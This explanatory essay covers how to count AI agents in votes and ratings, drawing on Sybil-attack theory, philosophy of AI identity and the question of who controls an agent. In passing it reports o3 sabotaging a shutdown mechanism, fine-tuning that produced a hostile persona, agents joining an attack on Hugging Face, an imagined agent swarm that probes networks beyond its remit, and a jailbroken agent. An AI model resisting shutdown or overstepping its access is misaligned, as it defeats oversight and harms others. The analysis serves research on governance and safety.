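# Counting AI agents as separate participants in collective decisions, and finding out who controls them

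## Why a headcount of AI agents can mislead

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI system to pursue a goal. It takes an action, such as sending a message, running code or making a booking, then uses the result to choose the next step. People and companies are beginning to send agents to act for them in collective decisions, such as voting on a rule, rating a supplier, debating a plan or dividing a resource that several parties want. These procedures usually give each participant one vote, one rating or one share, which is fair as long as each participant is a separate party.

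The number of people taking part in a decision roughly indicates how many separate interests and judgements are involved, because nobody can quickly produce another adult. But one company can start thousands of AI agents at little cost, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many people, interests or independent judgements are behind them.

### The basic terms

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a professor and a student leave their AI agents to arrange a half-hour meeting for the following week. The *model* is the trained AI system underneath an agent. It is defined by its weights, the numbers produced by training, and any number of copies can run at once. An *instance* is one running copy with its own context, such as one conversation or one task. The professor's *agent* consists of one or more instances together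 with instructions, memory and tools, including access to her calendar. She is its *principal*, the person it acts for. If the university's computing service configures the agent and keeps it running, the service is its *operator*. The *controller* is whoever can decide what the agent agrees to. Normally that is the professor, but if the computing service can rewrite the agent's instructions, it also has control, even if the professor believes otherwise.

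The numbers of models, instances, agents and principals can differ. The student's agent may run on the same model as the professor's, which makes one model, two agents and two principals. If the professor's agent then starts three helpers to read three calendars, there are five agents and still two principals. Instances are even less useful as a headcount. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as roughly one chat session and treats a regenerated answer as a new instance, so the count rises whenever a user retries a reply they dislike.

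Suppose that five companies, A to E, share a computing cluster, a large group of machines. Each company sends one agent to vote on the rules for whose jobs run first, how long a job may hold a machine, and who pays for idle time. Company A then starts 19 more agents, though it has no more machines or staff than before and has learned nothing new. It now holds 20 of the 24 votes, enough to pass any rule it likes, even if passing a rule takes a three-quarters majority. The other four companies' combined share of the votes has fallen from 80% to about 17%.

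### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists call it a *Sybil attack* when one party takes part under many identities to gain more influence than one participant is due. The term comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The standard result is from a 2002 paper by John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research. *The Sybil Attack* deals with peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks keep copies of a file on several machines so that one faulty machine does no harm, but this protection fails if the copies are all on one machine that uses several names.

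His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and the cryptography holds. An *entity* is an actual participant in the network, and an *identity* is a name it presents. Without a central authority to vouch for anyone, a participant can find out whether two identities belong to two entities only by testing them itself or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

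A test has to be something that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle by a short deadline. Douceur proved that an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass with ρ identities (rounded down). If A has twenty times the computing power of the smallest of the five companies, all twenty of A's agents can pass a puzzle that the smallest company can only just solve. The tests must also happen at the same time. If agents register one after another, A can reuse the same machines to solve each puzzle in turn, for as long as it likes.

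Vouching has the same weakness. If the cluster admits any agent that two admitted agents endorse, A can endorse an unlimited number of others once it has two agents inside. A doesn't need superior resources if B, C, D and E run their tests on different days. It can present one name to B and C and another to D and E, and end up with two identities, each properly endorsed. In general, a single weak entity can obtain |C|/q identities this way (rounded down), where |C| is the number of honest entities and q is the number of endorsements required.

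Douceur concluded from these proofs that a network without an authority must meet three conditions. All entities must have nearly identical resources. They must all validate every identity simultaneously, in coordination across the system. The number of vouchers required to accept an identity must exceed the number of faulty participants. He judged that no large network could satisfy these conditions, and AI agents make each one harder to meet.

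The assumption of equal resources is the least plausible. Agent operators range from a hobbyist with a rented server to firms with their own data centres, and a puzzle measures computing power, which is where they differ most. If the cluster makes the puzzle harder in order to keep out A's surplus agents, the smallest company drops out first. Simultaneous validation fails because agents start when they are needed for a task and disappear when it ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agent identities as transient and notes that in open settings no central party has the standing to set rules for everyone.

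The third condition requires a limit on the number of bad participants, and there is no such limit when the participants are agents. An attacker who needs q vouchers can start q agents. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero. The protocol gives newcomers very little weight, but the paper concedes that enough of them can overcome this. A thousand newcomers with a hundredth of a vote each, for example, have ten votes in total. Agents already far outnumber their human principals on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

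Douceur's result leaves an obvious solution, which is to appoint an authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity. Five companies that know one another can do this easily, for example by having whoever manages the cluster keep a register of voters. But it is hard to decide what the register should list, because what counts as an entity is fairly plain for computers on a network and unclear for agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity framework for autonomous agents, lists among its threats a swarm whose members all hold individually valid identities. A's twenty agents could truthfully register as twenty running programs with twenty genuine keys, and A would still win every vote.

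### From fake accounts to agents

Fake participants existed long before AI agents, but creating them used to take a lot of work. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016, with human staff writing the posts. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, though Schroeder and colleagues note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. Automated accounts took less work, but they repeated scripts, and platforms could catch them because they behaved too much alike.

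AI agents loosen both limits. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that starting a new instance is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. That number is rhetorical rather than measured, but starting an instance is almost certainly easier. The copies also don't have to look alike. Schroeder and colleagues expect one operator to run thousands of personas that each keep an identity and a memory, vary their tone, and adjust to replies while pursuing a shared objective.

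Much of that is forecast. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a statement from the University of British Columbia, where one of the co-authors works, still described full-scale swarms as theoretical in January 2026. Simpler manipulation is already common. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system in which AI agents register and collect ratings, and flags ratings that look like the product of Sybil attacks. On one blockchain, 81% of the rated agents that offered a service had received flagged ratings, and on another the share was between 94.0% and 98.5% in every quality class. Some flags will be wrong, but the error rate would have to be enormous for those ratings to be usable as a headcount.

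The larger change for collective decisions is that agents can argue. Twenty agents in a discussion add votes, as a stuffed ballot box does, but they can also try to persuade the other four voters. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive hostile agent, placed in a debate among AI agents, cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group to a false answer. Having many agents can also help in less visible ways. In one of their scheduling experiments, Chugh and colleagues had an adversary use several students' agents, each of which asked the professor's agent about a single weekday. In some runs, the adversary could combine the replies to reconstruct the professor's schedule for the whole week. Each request was harmless on its own, and a limit on what any one participant may ask would not have stopped the adversary.

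Many surplus agents exist for good reasons. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding, where one agent commonly splits a job into parts and starts worker agents to do them in parallel.

Arbel and colleagues open with an imagined case from 2030. A householder taps "Yes" when an app offers to improve a slow internet connection, and a Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a rival company's model, and a group of small, cheap agents probes the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because at least one of these AI systems had been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody in the house had multiplied agents in order to cheat. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen,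 which is a question about what they call thick identity, the division of AI systems into separate and lasting agents.

Company A may be just as innocent. Perhaps it has twenty departments and gave each an agent to schedule its jobs, and the cluster's software enrolled every agent as a voter. A search for attackers would then find none, and A would still hold 20 of 24 votes. Even if A is honest, the five companies have to decide how much its agents should count.

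### Three things a headcount may stand for

How many participants to count depends on the purpose of the count. A headcount can be used to represent interests, limit power, or pool evidence. In a meeting of people, one number usually works well enough for all three, so nobody has to specify the purpose. With the five companies, the three purposes call for different numbers.

Suppose the vote is about whose jobs run first. The companies have votes because the rule will help or hurt them, so the count should include everyone who stands to gain or lose. If A's extra agents are only tools of A, they add no one to that count. But counting only the five companies may also be wrong. If company E uses its share of the cluster only to run jobs for thirty small clinics, each with its own deadlines, then four companies and thirty clinics have something at stake. That makes 34 interests, and one vote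 for E seems too few.

If the worry is that one party could impose its will on the rest, the companies should count controllers. A counts once, whether it runs one agent or twenty. If a holding company owns both B and C and directs how they vote, B and C count as one, so the five companies have four controllers. The clinics don't change this count as long as E alone decides how its agent votes.

If the companies vote on a factual question, such as whether new scheduling software will crash under a heavy load, they need a third count, the number of independent sources behind the answers. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In the first group, one analyst has studied the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and a third has interviewed suppliers. The analysts in the second group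 give different and detailed arguments, but all three took them from the same credit-rating report, so their three votes are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Bara states this precisely. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports already in hand and Z a new report. Z adds nothing when I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, meaning that someone who already has R would learn nothing more about Θ from Z. This holds whatever the wording, the argument or the name on the report, and whether the repetition is honest or fraudulent.

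Bara tested the effect of miscounting with more than 20,000 calls to an AI agent that read and reported on synthetic documents. He combined the reports as if they were independent and checked how often the resulting range of estimates contained the true value. It did so 94.0% of the time with one report from one source, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from that same source. The extra reports had made the range much narrower without adding new information. When he held the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate sources from 1 to 16, the problem went away.

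If all twenty of A's agents read the same test log, and the agents of B to E all rely on one report from the software's vendor, the 24 votes are based on only two pieces of evidence. But A's extra agents could be useful here. If each had tested the software on a different machine, A would contribute closer to twenty observations than to one, though still fewer than twenty, because agents built on the same model tend to misread things in the same way.

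This is a problem for any single ballot that serves two purposes. Suppose the companies vote once on whether to adopt the new software, and that vote settles both whether it is safe and whose jobs it will favour. Cutting A to one vote protects the others from A's power but also discards most of what A's nineteen other tests found.

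## What counts as one AI agent

The five companies could write "one agent, one vote" into the cluster's rules, but they would have to define "agent". Suppose all 24 agents run on the same model, each has three conversations open, and A's twenty agents decide together how to vote. The cluster has one voter if the companies count models, five if they count agents that decide together as one, 24 if they count each agent separately, and 72 if they count conversations.

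*Position* (2025), a paper that objects to treating language-model agents like ordinary agents, requires any definition of an agent to give clear criteria for what belongs to the agent and what doesn't, and an observer must have some way to check whether a given system meets them. Seven units are worth considering: the weights, the running instance, the persona, the configured agent with its memory, the group of cooperating agents, the account or key, and the bundle of coherent goals. They range from the account or key, which is the easiest to check but reveals almost nothing about who is taking part, to the bundle of goals, which reveals the most but is the hardest to check.

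### Weights and running instances

On the simplest definition, two systems are the same agent if they run on the same weights. Anyone who has both weight files can check this by comparing them. By this definition, the cluster counts as one agent, even though five companies with competing jobs sent the agents in it.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this definition in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three reasons. A model is an abstract function, which exists whether or not any computer runs it. It stays the same throughout a conversation, while the thing the user is talking to changes. And the same model behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

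Counting each running instance as an agent avoids the first two problems, but "instance" can mean a machine or a conversation. A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running the model. One conversation can pass through several of them, with one reply computed in New York and the next in Texas. A single chip can also work on many conversations at once, so the number of machines is not a useful guide to the number of participants. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, crediting Chalmers, compares this to a shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on machines around the world and is still one cart. By this definition the cluster has 72 voters, and any company can add another by opening a new conversation.

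Engineers can make running instances exactly countable. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as one operating-system process and uses the process number as the agent's identity. A helper started by an agent gets a new number, while an agent that replaces its own running program keeps the same one. But the count depends on how the operator divides the work, and an operator who wants more voters only has to start more processes.

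### What lasts through a conversation

Chalmers prefers a different unit, the *thread*, which is a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation so far from the one before. Some chatbot services pass a hard question to a slower, more capable model mid-conversation. If each virtual instance is a separate agent, the user has then talked to two agents without noticing. A thread continues when the model changes.

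Chalmers judges candidates for the thing we talk to by five criteria. It should process what we type and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, really have the ones it appears to have, and be a single unified system. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. He compares the result to *Severance*, a television series whose characters have separate memories for work and home. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this approach avoids the interesting question of what, if anything, these systems experience. That complaint is fair for a theory of minds, but the five companies don't need an answer to decide whose jobs run first.

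Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about what happens when the model changes. As a language model reads or writes each token (a word or part of a word), it stores intermediate results that it uses to choose later tokens. Even in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to the 100 earlier tokens, through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers.

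Some of these connections carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude to write a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a signal for "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it steered the choice of words until the line ended with "rabbit". Suppose a different model takes over after the first two words, "His hunger". It receives the text but can't use the first model's stored results, so it has to reread the whole conversation and form its own plan, and it might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation has contained two minds, one after the other. They see no comparable break when the same model moves to another server, because it rebuilds almost exactly the same internal state when it rereads the text.

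The philosopher Jonathan Birch is more sceptical. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the calculation to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. The stored results are good evidence that more information passes between steps than he allows, but they don't settle whether that information makes one mind. Beckmann and Butlin admit that even the effect of changing the model is debatable, since a person might conceivably survive brain surgery that did something similar.

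None of this gives the companies a usable count. Threads and virtual instances were designed to identify what one user is talking to, and each new chat adds one of each. An agent with three open conversations has three threads and three virtual instances.

### Personas

A *persona*, in Beckmann and Butlin's sense, is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits that a model can adopt repeatedly. Developers train their models to adopt one, the helpful assistant. Researchers discovered another by accident when they trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while a comparison model trained on secure code gave none. The training seems to have moved the model into a different persona that it could already adopt, since learning to write insecure code doesn't explain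 those answers.

Personas would be a poor unit for counting agents if a model had an endless supply of them. One study prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and looked for patterns in their internal activity. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, but nineteen were needed in another. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited. They also distinguish personas from roles in the ordinary sense, since a model that plays Charles Darwin on request usually keeps its helpful assistant persona.

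They derive two definitions from this. On the *instance-persona* view, one mind is a stretch of one conversation during which the model stays in one persona, so the cluster has at least 72 minds. On the *model-persona* view, one mind is all the machinery in a model that is at work whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation. If all 24 agents behave as the helpful assistant, the cluster again counts as one mind.

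Personas matter for collective decisions because a conversation can change them. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation that gradually leads the model Qwen 3 32B to present itself as a conscious being, and asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they edited the stored traces of the persona from its earlier replies, without changing the text, it always called itself a language model. The experiment was small and used one model, but it suggests that a long debate could change the values an agent had when its principal sent it.

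It is less clear whether the change creates a new agent. The new persona still has access to everything the old one said and planned, which Beckmann and Butlin count as a real problem for the instance-persona view. They compare the case to that of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His friends said that he was no longer Gage, but most people would say that he was the same man with a damaged brain. When an agent's persona changes, the companies have good reason to check its vote with its principal, but the change shouldn't entitle anyone to another ballot.

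### Configured agents, groups and keys

The *configured agent* is an agent in the everyday sense. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formal definition of such a system, which it writes as

Λ = (L, ctrl, X, M, O_tool, O_ver).

L is the interface to the model, and ctrl is the program that manages the agent's work. X is the active context, the material available to the next model call. M is the persistent memory. It lasts across calls, but the agent has to copy a stored item back into X before the model can use it. O_tool connects the agent to its tools, and O_ver connects it to a verifier that checks results.

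By this definition the cluster has 24 agents, the number most people would give, because an agent's three conversations share one setup and one memory. But the definition is meant for measuring the cost of running an agent, and it doesn't specify when two setups are the same agent. If A changes one word in an agent's instructions, the system is slightly different, but it hardly seems like a new participant. If A's twenty agents all read and write the same memory, it is unclear why they should count as twenty. A can also save one setup under twenty names.

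A larger unit is the *group of cooperating agents*, a set of agents that coordinate their actions to produce a joint result, whether through messages, a shared plan or one agent that assigns the work. A's twenty agents form one group, so the cluster has five participants. But if A's and B's agents agreed to swap a night-time slot for a daytime one, this definition would put them in the same group, even though A and B are still two parties with opposed interests, like any buyer and seller.

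The easiest unit for computers to handle is the *account or key*. A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages, and others can check the signature almost instantly. Under this definition, each key in the cluster's register counts as one participant. But twenty agents can share a key, and one agent can hold a thousand keys. Keys help prevent anyone from using the same ballot twice, but the companies still have to decide who should get a key.

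### Thick identity

Arbel and colleagues choose their unit with legal liability in mind. They expect agents to do harm that their human principals neither ordered nor could reasonably have prevented, and they want the law to be able to penalise the agents directly. A penalty changes behaviour only if it falls on whatever has the goals that led to the harm. They therefore define thick identity by goals, and say the law should divide AI systems into separate, lasting units that outsiders can recognise and that each pursue a coherent set of aims. Connecting an action to a human principal is a separate task, which they call thin identity.

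Their story of the householder and the Claude agent that copied itself seventeen times shows how badly the other units can work for counting agents. When the FBI arrives, the small agents that probed the router no longer exist. An agent that gave its name as Claude, with a build number nobody recognises, had approved one of the connections. The remaining systems all insist they stayed within the householder's instructions. Even if all the Claudes count as one agent, it is unclear whether the other companies' models are part of it or separate agents.

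Arbel and colleagues use a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals should decide what counts as one agent. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna does not deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Suppose instead that both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, or give Betty all her money before a court can take it. To deter them, the law has to punish both, as if they were one agent. Arbel and colleagues mention a real case with a similar problem, in which a Brazilian court ordered two identical twins to both pay child support because a DNA test could not show which one was the father.

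The same reasoning applies to A's twenty agents. They count as twenty if each wants only its own department's jobs to run first, because they are then rivals, even though they work for the same company. They count as only one, with twenty ballots, if each is satisfied when any of A's jobs runs first.

Comparing the agents' instructions isn't enough to tell whether they are separate. Many goals are *indexical*, meaning that they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If all five companies gave their agents the same instruction, "get our jobs run first", the agents would have five conflicting goals. Different instructions don't guarantee separate agents either. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one asked to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They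 think it would be hard to tell whether both copies would be fairly content with any flight or each would fight for its own destination.

They name six reasons why this kind of counting is difficult. In a *swarm* such as the eighteen Claudes, it is hard to find where one bundle of beliefs and desires ends and the next begins. *Cross-model coordination* makes company names a poor guide, because systems from different developers can work together closely. Amazon's Alexa, which appears in the story as another participant, already runs on a customised version of Claude. *Gradual replacement* means an agent can receive new weights, then new instructions, then a new context, until nothing of the original is left. *Rapid creation and destruction* means some agents last for one short task and others for years, so a rule that suits one kind may not suit the other. *Copying* can include the weights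 alone, the weights and instructions, or the whole history, and someone then has to decide which copy is the original. Finally, the *limits of observation* mean even a correct definition may be impossible to apply, because nobody can yet read an agent's goals directly from its weights.

Arbel and colleagues analyze the swarm using John Locke's idea that mental states belong to one thinker if they interact with one another, and with no others, in the way mental states characteristically do. When agents constantly exchange messages, it is unclear where one thinker ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin's work suggests drawing the boundary around each conversation, because the connections inside a conversation carry far more information than the text passed between agents. But that would make every conversation a separate thinker, and Arbel and colleagues want a unit that can include a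 whole swarm.

### Four hard cases

Each definition can be tested on four cases. In the first, company B copies its agent, including its memory, and after a week of different work the two copies favour different rules. In the second, C's supplier upgrades the model that C's agent runs on and changes nothing else. In the third, rivals D and E rent the same model. In the fourth, test runs that a developer started separately begin to cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and they could count as 700 participants or as one group.

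| Unit | A copy diverges after a week | The model is upgraded | Two rivals run the same model | Separate test runs begin to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One | A new agent | One | One per model |
| Running instance (one conversation) | At least two | A new agent in each conversation | At least two | At least one per run |
| Thread (Chalmers) | At least two, with a shared past | The same agent | At least two | At least one per run |
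| Persona (model-persona view) | One, while both keep the same persona | A new agent | One, if both use the assistant persona | One per persona in each model |
| Configured agent | Two | The same agent, if memory matters most | Two | One per run, unless they share a memory |
| Cooperating group | One if they still coordinate, otherwise two | The same group | Two | Many, then one |
| Account or key | One if they share a key, two if the copy registers | The same account | Two | One per key |
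| Coherent goals | One, then two | The same agent only if its goals survive | Two, if each wants its own company to win | One if they share an aim, many if each only wants to finish its own task |

The case of the two rivals is the easiest, and it rules out both the weights view and the model-persona view as ways of allocating votes. Either view would count D and E as one participant because they use the same supplier, so a company could lose its separate vote by choosing a popular model.

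Counting agents by their goals gives the most sensible answer for B's copies, but that answer changes over time. There is one set of goals at the moment of copying and two a week later, and nobody can say exactly when the second agent appeared. If B gained a vote once the goals diverged, it could gain as many votes as it liked by making copies and giving them different work. The companies would do better to rule that copying never creates a vote, whatever the copies later become.

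The companies can agree on how to treat the upgrade even though the philosophers disagree about it. Suppose C's agent promises on Monday to support B's proposal on Friday, and the upgrade happens on Wednesday. According to Chalmers, the agent that made the promise still exists if the same conversation continues. According to Beckmann and Butlin, a different mind has taken over. Either way, B will reasonably expect C to keep the promise, which suggests that commitments should attach to C and its registered key.

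The definition that otherwise does best has the most trouble with cooperating test runs. The agents may share tips so that each can pass its own test, like students comparing notes before an exam, or each may be willing to give up its own result for a common aim, which is closer to the second version of Anna and Betty. The messages they exchange could look much the same in either case.

### Reading goals from behaviour

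Counting by goals is useful only if someone can find out what the goals are. Arbel and colleagues call their approach behaviourist. They ask only whether a collection of systems acts as if it were rationally pursuing a set of goals, not whether an AI system is conscious or really wants anything. One of them, Simon Goldstein, has defended a related position with the philosopher Harvey Lederman. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise it, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and the right way to divide up AI systems is the one that predicts behaviour accurately from fairly simple descriptions without dividing them too finely.

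The companies could apply this to their voting records. If the single description "wants A's jobs to finish sooner" predicts the votes of all A's agents as well as twenty separate descriptions would, the agents probably count as one. Votes are weak evidence, though, because B and C may vote alike on every rule only because they run similar jobs. Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. Votes on rules that help one of A's departments and hurt another would be informative, but there may be few of them. Once A knows that its agents lose votes by agreeing, it can also tell some of them to disagree on questions that don't matter.

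Researchers can design experiments to help show what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, on whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, every model that had already resisted did so more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies, which would be a reason to count the copies together.

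That inference is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The effect of changing "yourself" to "the machine" appeared only in o3. A warning that a model will never run again may also affect its behaviour for other reasons, such as the prompt's resemblance to the many stories about machines that fight to survive. Even if the inference is correct, the number of agents may not stay the same. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems represent themselves, argues that many of these self-models are unstable and that ordinary design choices shape them. A developer could then change the number by training a model to represent its copies differently.

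A deeper objection is that present systems have no stable goals to find. *Position* argues that language-model agents seem to meet the criteria for agency, but that closer examination makes this doubtful. The persona experiments support this, since an agent whose values can change over a conversation doesn't obviously have lasting aims.

Arbel and colleagues reply that pursuing goals is what makes agents worth paying for. An agent asked to arrange a poetry reading chooses the place and the guests, deals with clashing schedules, and tries something else when a plan fails. No human makes those decisions, so describing the agent as a mere tool explains little. They add that by early 2026 such systems could complete software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. They accept that these are imperfect agents, and say that by "want" they mean only a pattern of behaviour. They built an online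 simulation in which sceptical readers can change the legal penalties and see how real models respond.

This is a good reply to anyone who denies that agents pursue goals at all, but it doesn't show that the goals outlast the task. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to six sources: its training data, two kinds of further training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and the environment. The last two change from one job to the next, so the goals presumably change too. They would place agents inside a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, and rely on the risk of losing its property to make the agents sort themselves into coherent units, so nobody would have to measure the goals.

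A vote requires less stability than a system of liability, because an agent's goals only have to stay the same from the start of the debate until the ballot. But an agent's persona is most likely to shift during the debate, so agents may not meet even this lower standard in long discussions.

### Which unit for which purpose

None of the seven units works for representing interests, because none matches who has something at stake, unless AI systems have interests of their own. Beckmann and Butlin think such interests would most likely belong to something with coherent preferences, and they regard virtual instances and both kinds of persona as serious candidates. Depending on the candidate, the cluster would count as anything from one participant to 72 or more, which is too wide a range to base votes on.

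Limiting power still requires counting controllers, but thick identity is a useful supplement because it can reveal shared goals that ownership records miss. If agents from B and C began to pursue a shared aim that neither company had chosen, the records would still show two independent voters, while a count by goals would show one. Cooperation alone would justify a closer look, but no one should lose a vote over it, since rivals also make deals.

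For pooling evidence, the configured agent is the best unit to start with, because its tools and memory determine what it has observed. The companies still have to reduce the count for shared sources and shared weights. Different goals don't make the agents' evidence independent, since A's agent and B's agent may have opposite goals and still have read the same test log.

Beckmann and Butlin report that other philosophers similarly suggest that the right level for counting language models depends on the context. The cluster's register could give every configured agent a key and record the agent's model, principal and controller. The companies could then give A one vote on whose jobs run first, and still read the test reports of all twenty of its agents before deciding whether the new software is safe.

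## Who controls an agent

Suppose company D owns one of the agents that vote on the cluster's rules. D rents the underlying model from its developer and pays a hosting firm to keep the agent running. A consultant wrote the agent's instructions, and a bank lent D the money to pay for all of this. The cluster's register has an entry for the agent's controller, and any of these five parties might seem to belong there.

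For counting votes, *control* is the power to decide how an agent votes. A party has sole control if it can make the agent vote either way and nobody else may overrule it. Parties share control if they must agree on the agent's vote, or if each decides its vote on some questions. Control includes rights that the holder has never used, and power that someone takes without permission, as soon as they use it. A practical test is to ask who may change the agent's vote the night before the ballot, and who may then change it back.

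D is the controller under this test, as long as it can rewrite the instructions. Owners usually have control, but D could give it up, for instance by signing a contract to follow the consultant's choices. The consultant controls nothing while D is free to reject its drafts. The hosting firm can switch the agent off, which would deprive D of a vote, but it can't choose how D votes unless it may also change the instructions. The bank paid for the agent but doesn't control it, though a loan agreement that let the bank dictate D's votes would make it a controller. E's thirty clinics are not controllers, because benefiting from a vote isn't control.

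The developer is the hardest of the five to place, because it has influenced every agent built on its model.

### How developers, operators and users shape an agent

Arbel and colleagues describe how a model is trained before anyone rents it. It first learns to predict text, which gives it no particular aim. The developer then rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, hoping that the model will generalise from the examples to the intended values. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy that pees indoors. The puppy may learn not to pee in the living room but still pee in the bedroom. In another round of training, the developer rewards the model for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs or code with a set of tests. This makes the model better at long tasks, and Arbel and colleagues think it also makes the model more inclined to pursue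 goals.

The developer has influenced how the model handles almost any request, but has given no instruction about whose jobs should run first on a particular cluster. The operator supplies the standing instructions, the tools and the memory. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) studied such instructions on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where people write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. It describes the agents as closer to "directed personas than independent actors", although other agents' posts also affect what they do. The user then makes a specific request, such as "support the rule that favours short jobs".

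An agent's training, its operator and its user can all affect one vote. Training may have made the agent cautious about untested software, the operator may have told it to protect the company's overnight jobs, and the user may have asked it to vote yes. But only the operator and the user normally choose a side in a particular ballot. When they are different parties, the controller is whichever one can overrule the other. A company that rents a ready-made agent can usually tell it how to vote, but if the operator's standing instructions take priority on some questions, the company and the operator share control.

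If the developer counted as the controller of every agent built on its model, rivals that rent the same model would be treated as one party. Counting agents by their weights has the same problem. The rivals could become separate parties again by renting from different developers, even though the same people would still be making the decisions. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about blame. When the logs of a break-in show an agent that calls itself Claude, nobody should assume that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the break-in, because a user's malice or mistake is a more likely cause.

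A serious objection is that if one developer hosted the model behind all 24 agents, it could change every vote overnight by adding a line to each request. An ordinary service contract gives it no right to do this, so it isn't a controller until it tries. If it did, perhaps because it also rents out machines and would profit from a certain rule, it would control every agent on that ballot. That is one reason for the register to list each agent's model. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer doesn't have this power over copies that others run.

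### Thin identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for the link from an AI's action to a human principal, who should ideally be the person best able to control the AI. Their model is the "know your customer" rules that require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people. Without such a link, a court can't judge whether someone was careless, because it doesn't know which AI acted or who sent it. A government that licensed medical agents would also need the link to punish unlicensed providers.

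Finding out who controls an agent means tracing the link back through every agent involved. In one explanation that Arbel and colleagues give for their story of the hijacked home network, a single user tricks a GPT-7 agent into ignoring its safeguards and tells it to take over other people's machines by posing as a network service. GPT-7 starts fifteen copies of Qwen, a cheaper model, which set a trap for the householder's Claude agent. An investigator who looked only for the Claude agent's principal would find the householder, who had only tapped "Yes".

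Criminals will hide their links to their agents, but Arbel and colleagues argue that honest principals have a reason to do so as well. Anyone who uses an agent risks being liable for its mistakes, so, other things equal, they would prefer that nobody could trace the agent to them. The incentive is even more direct in a vote. If the cluster allows one vote per controller and A controls twenty agents, A loses 19 votes when the others find out.

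Some reasons for secrecy deserve protection. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes someone who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and someone looking for a new contract without their current clients knowing. An agent's requests can reveal what a person is trying to do and under what constraints, and a shared identifier across services would let them combine what each has learned. Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent is authorized to do something without finding out who authorized it.

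That is enough for booking a hotel but not for counting votes, which requires the companies to know whether two agents share a controller. They don't necessarily need the controller's name. A registrar could keep the names private and publish only which agents share a controller, for example using signed credentials.

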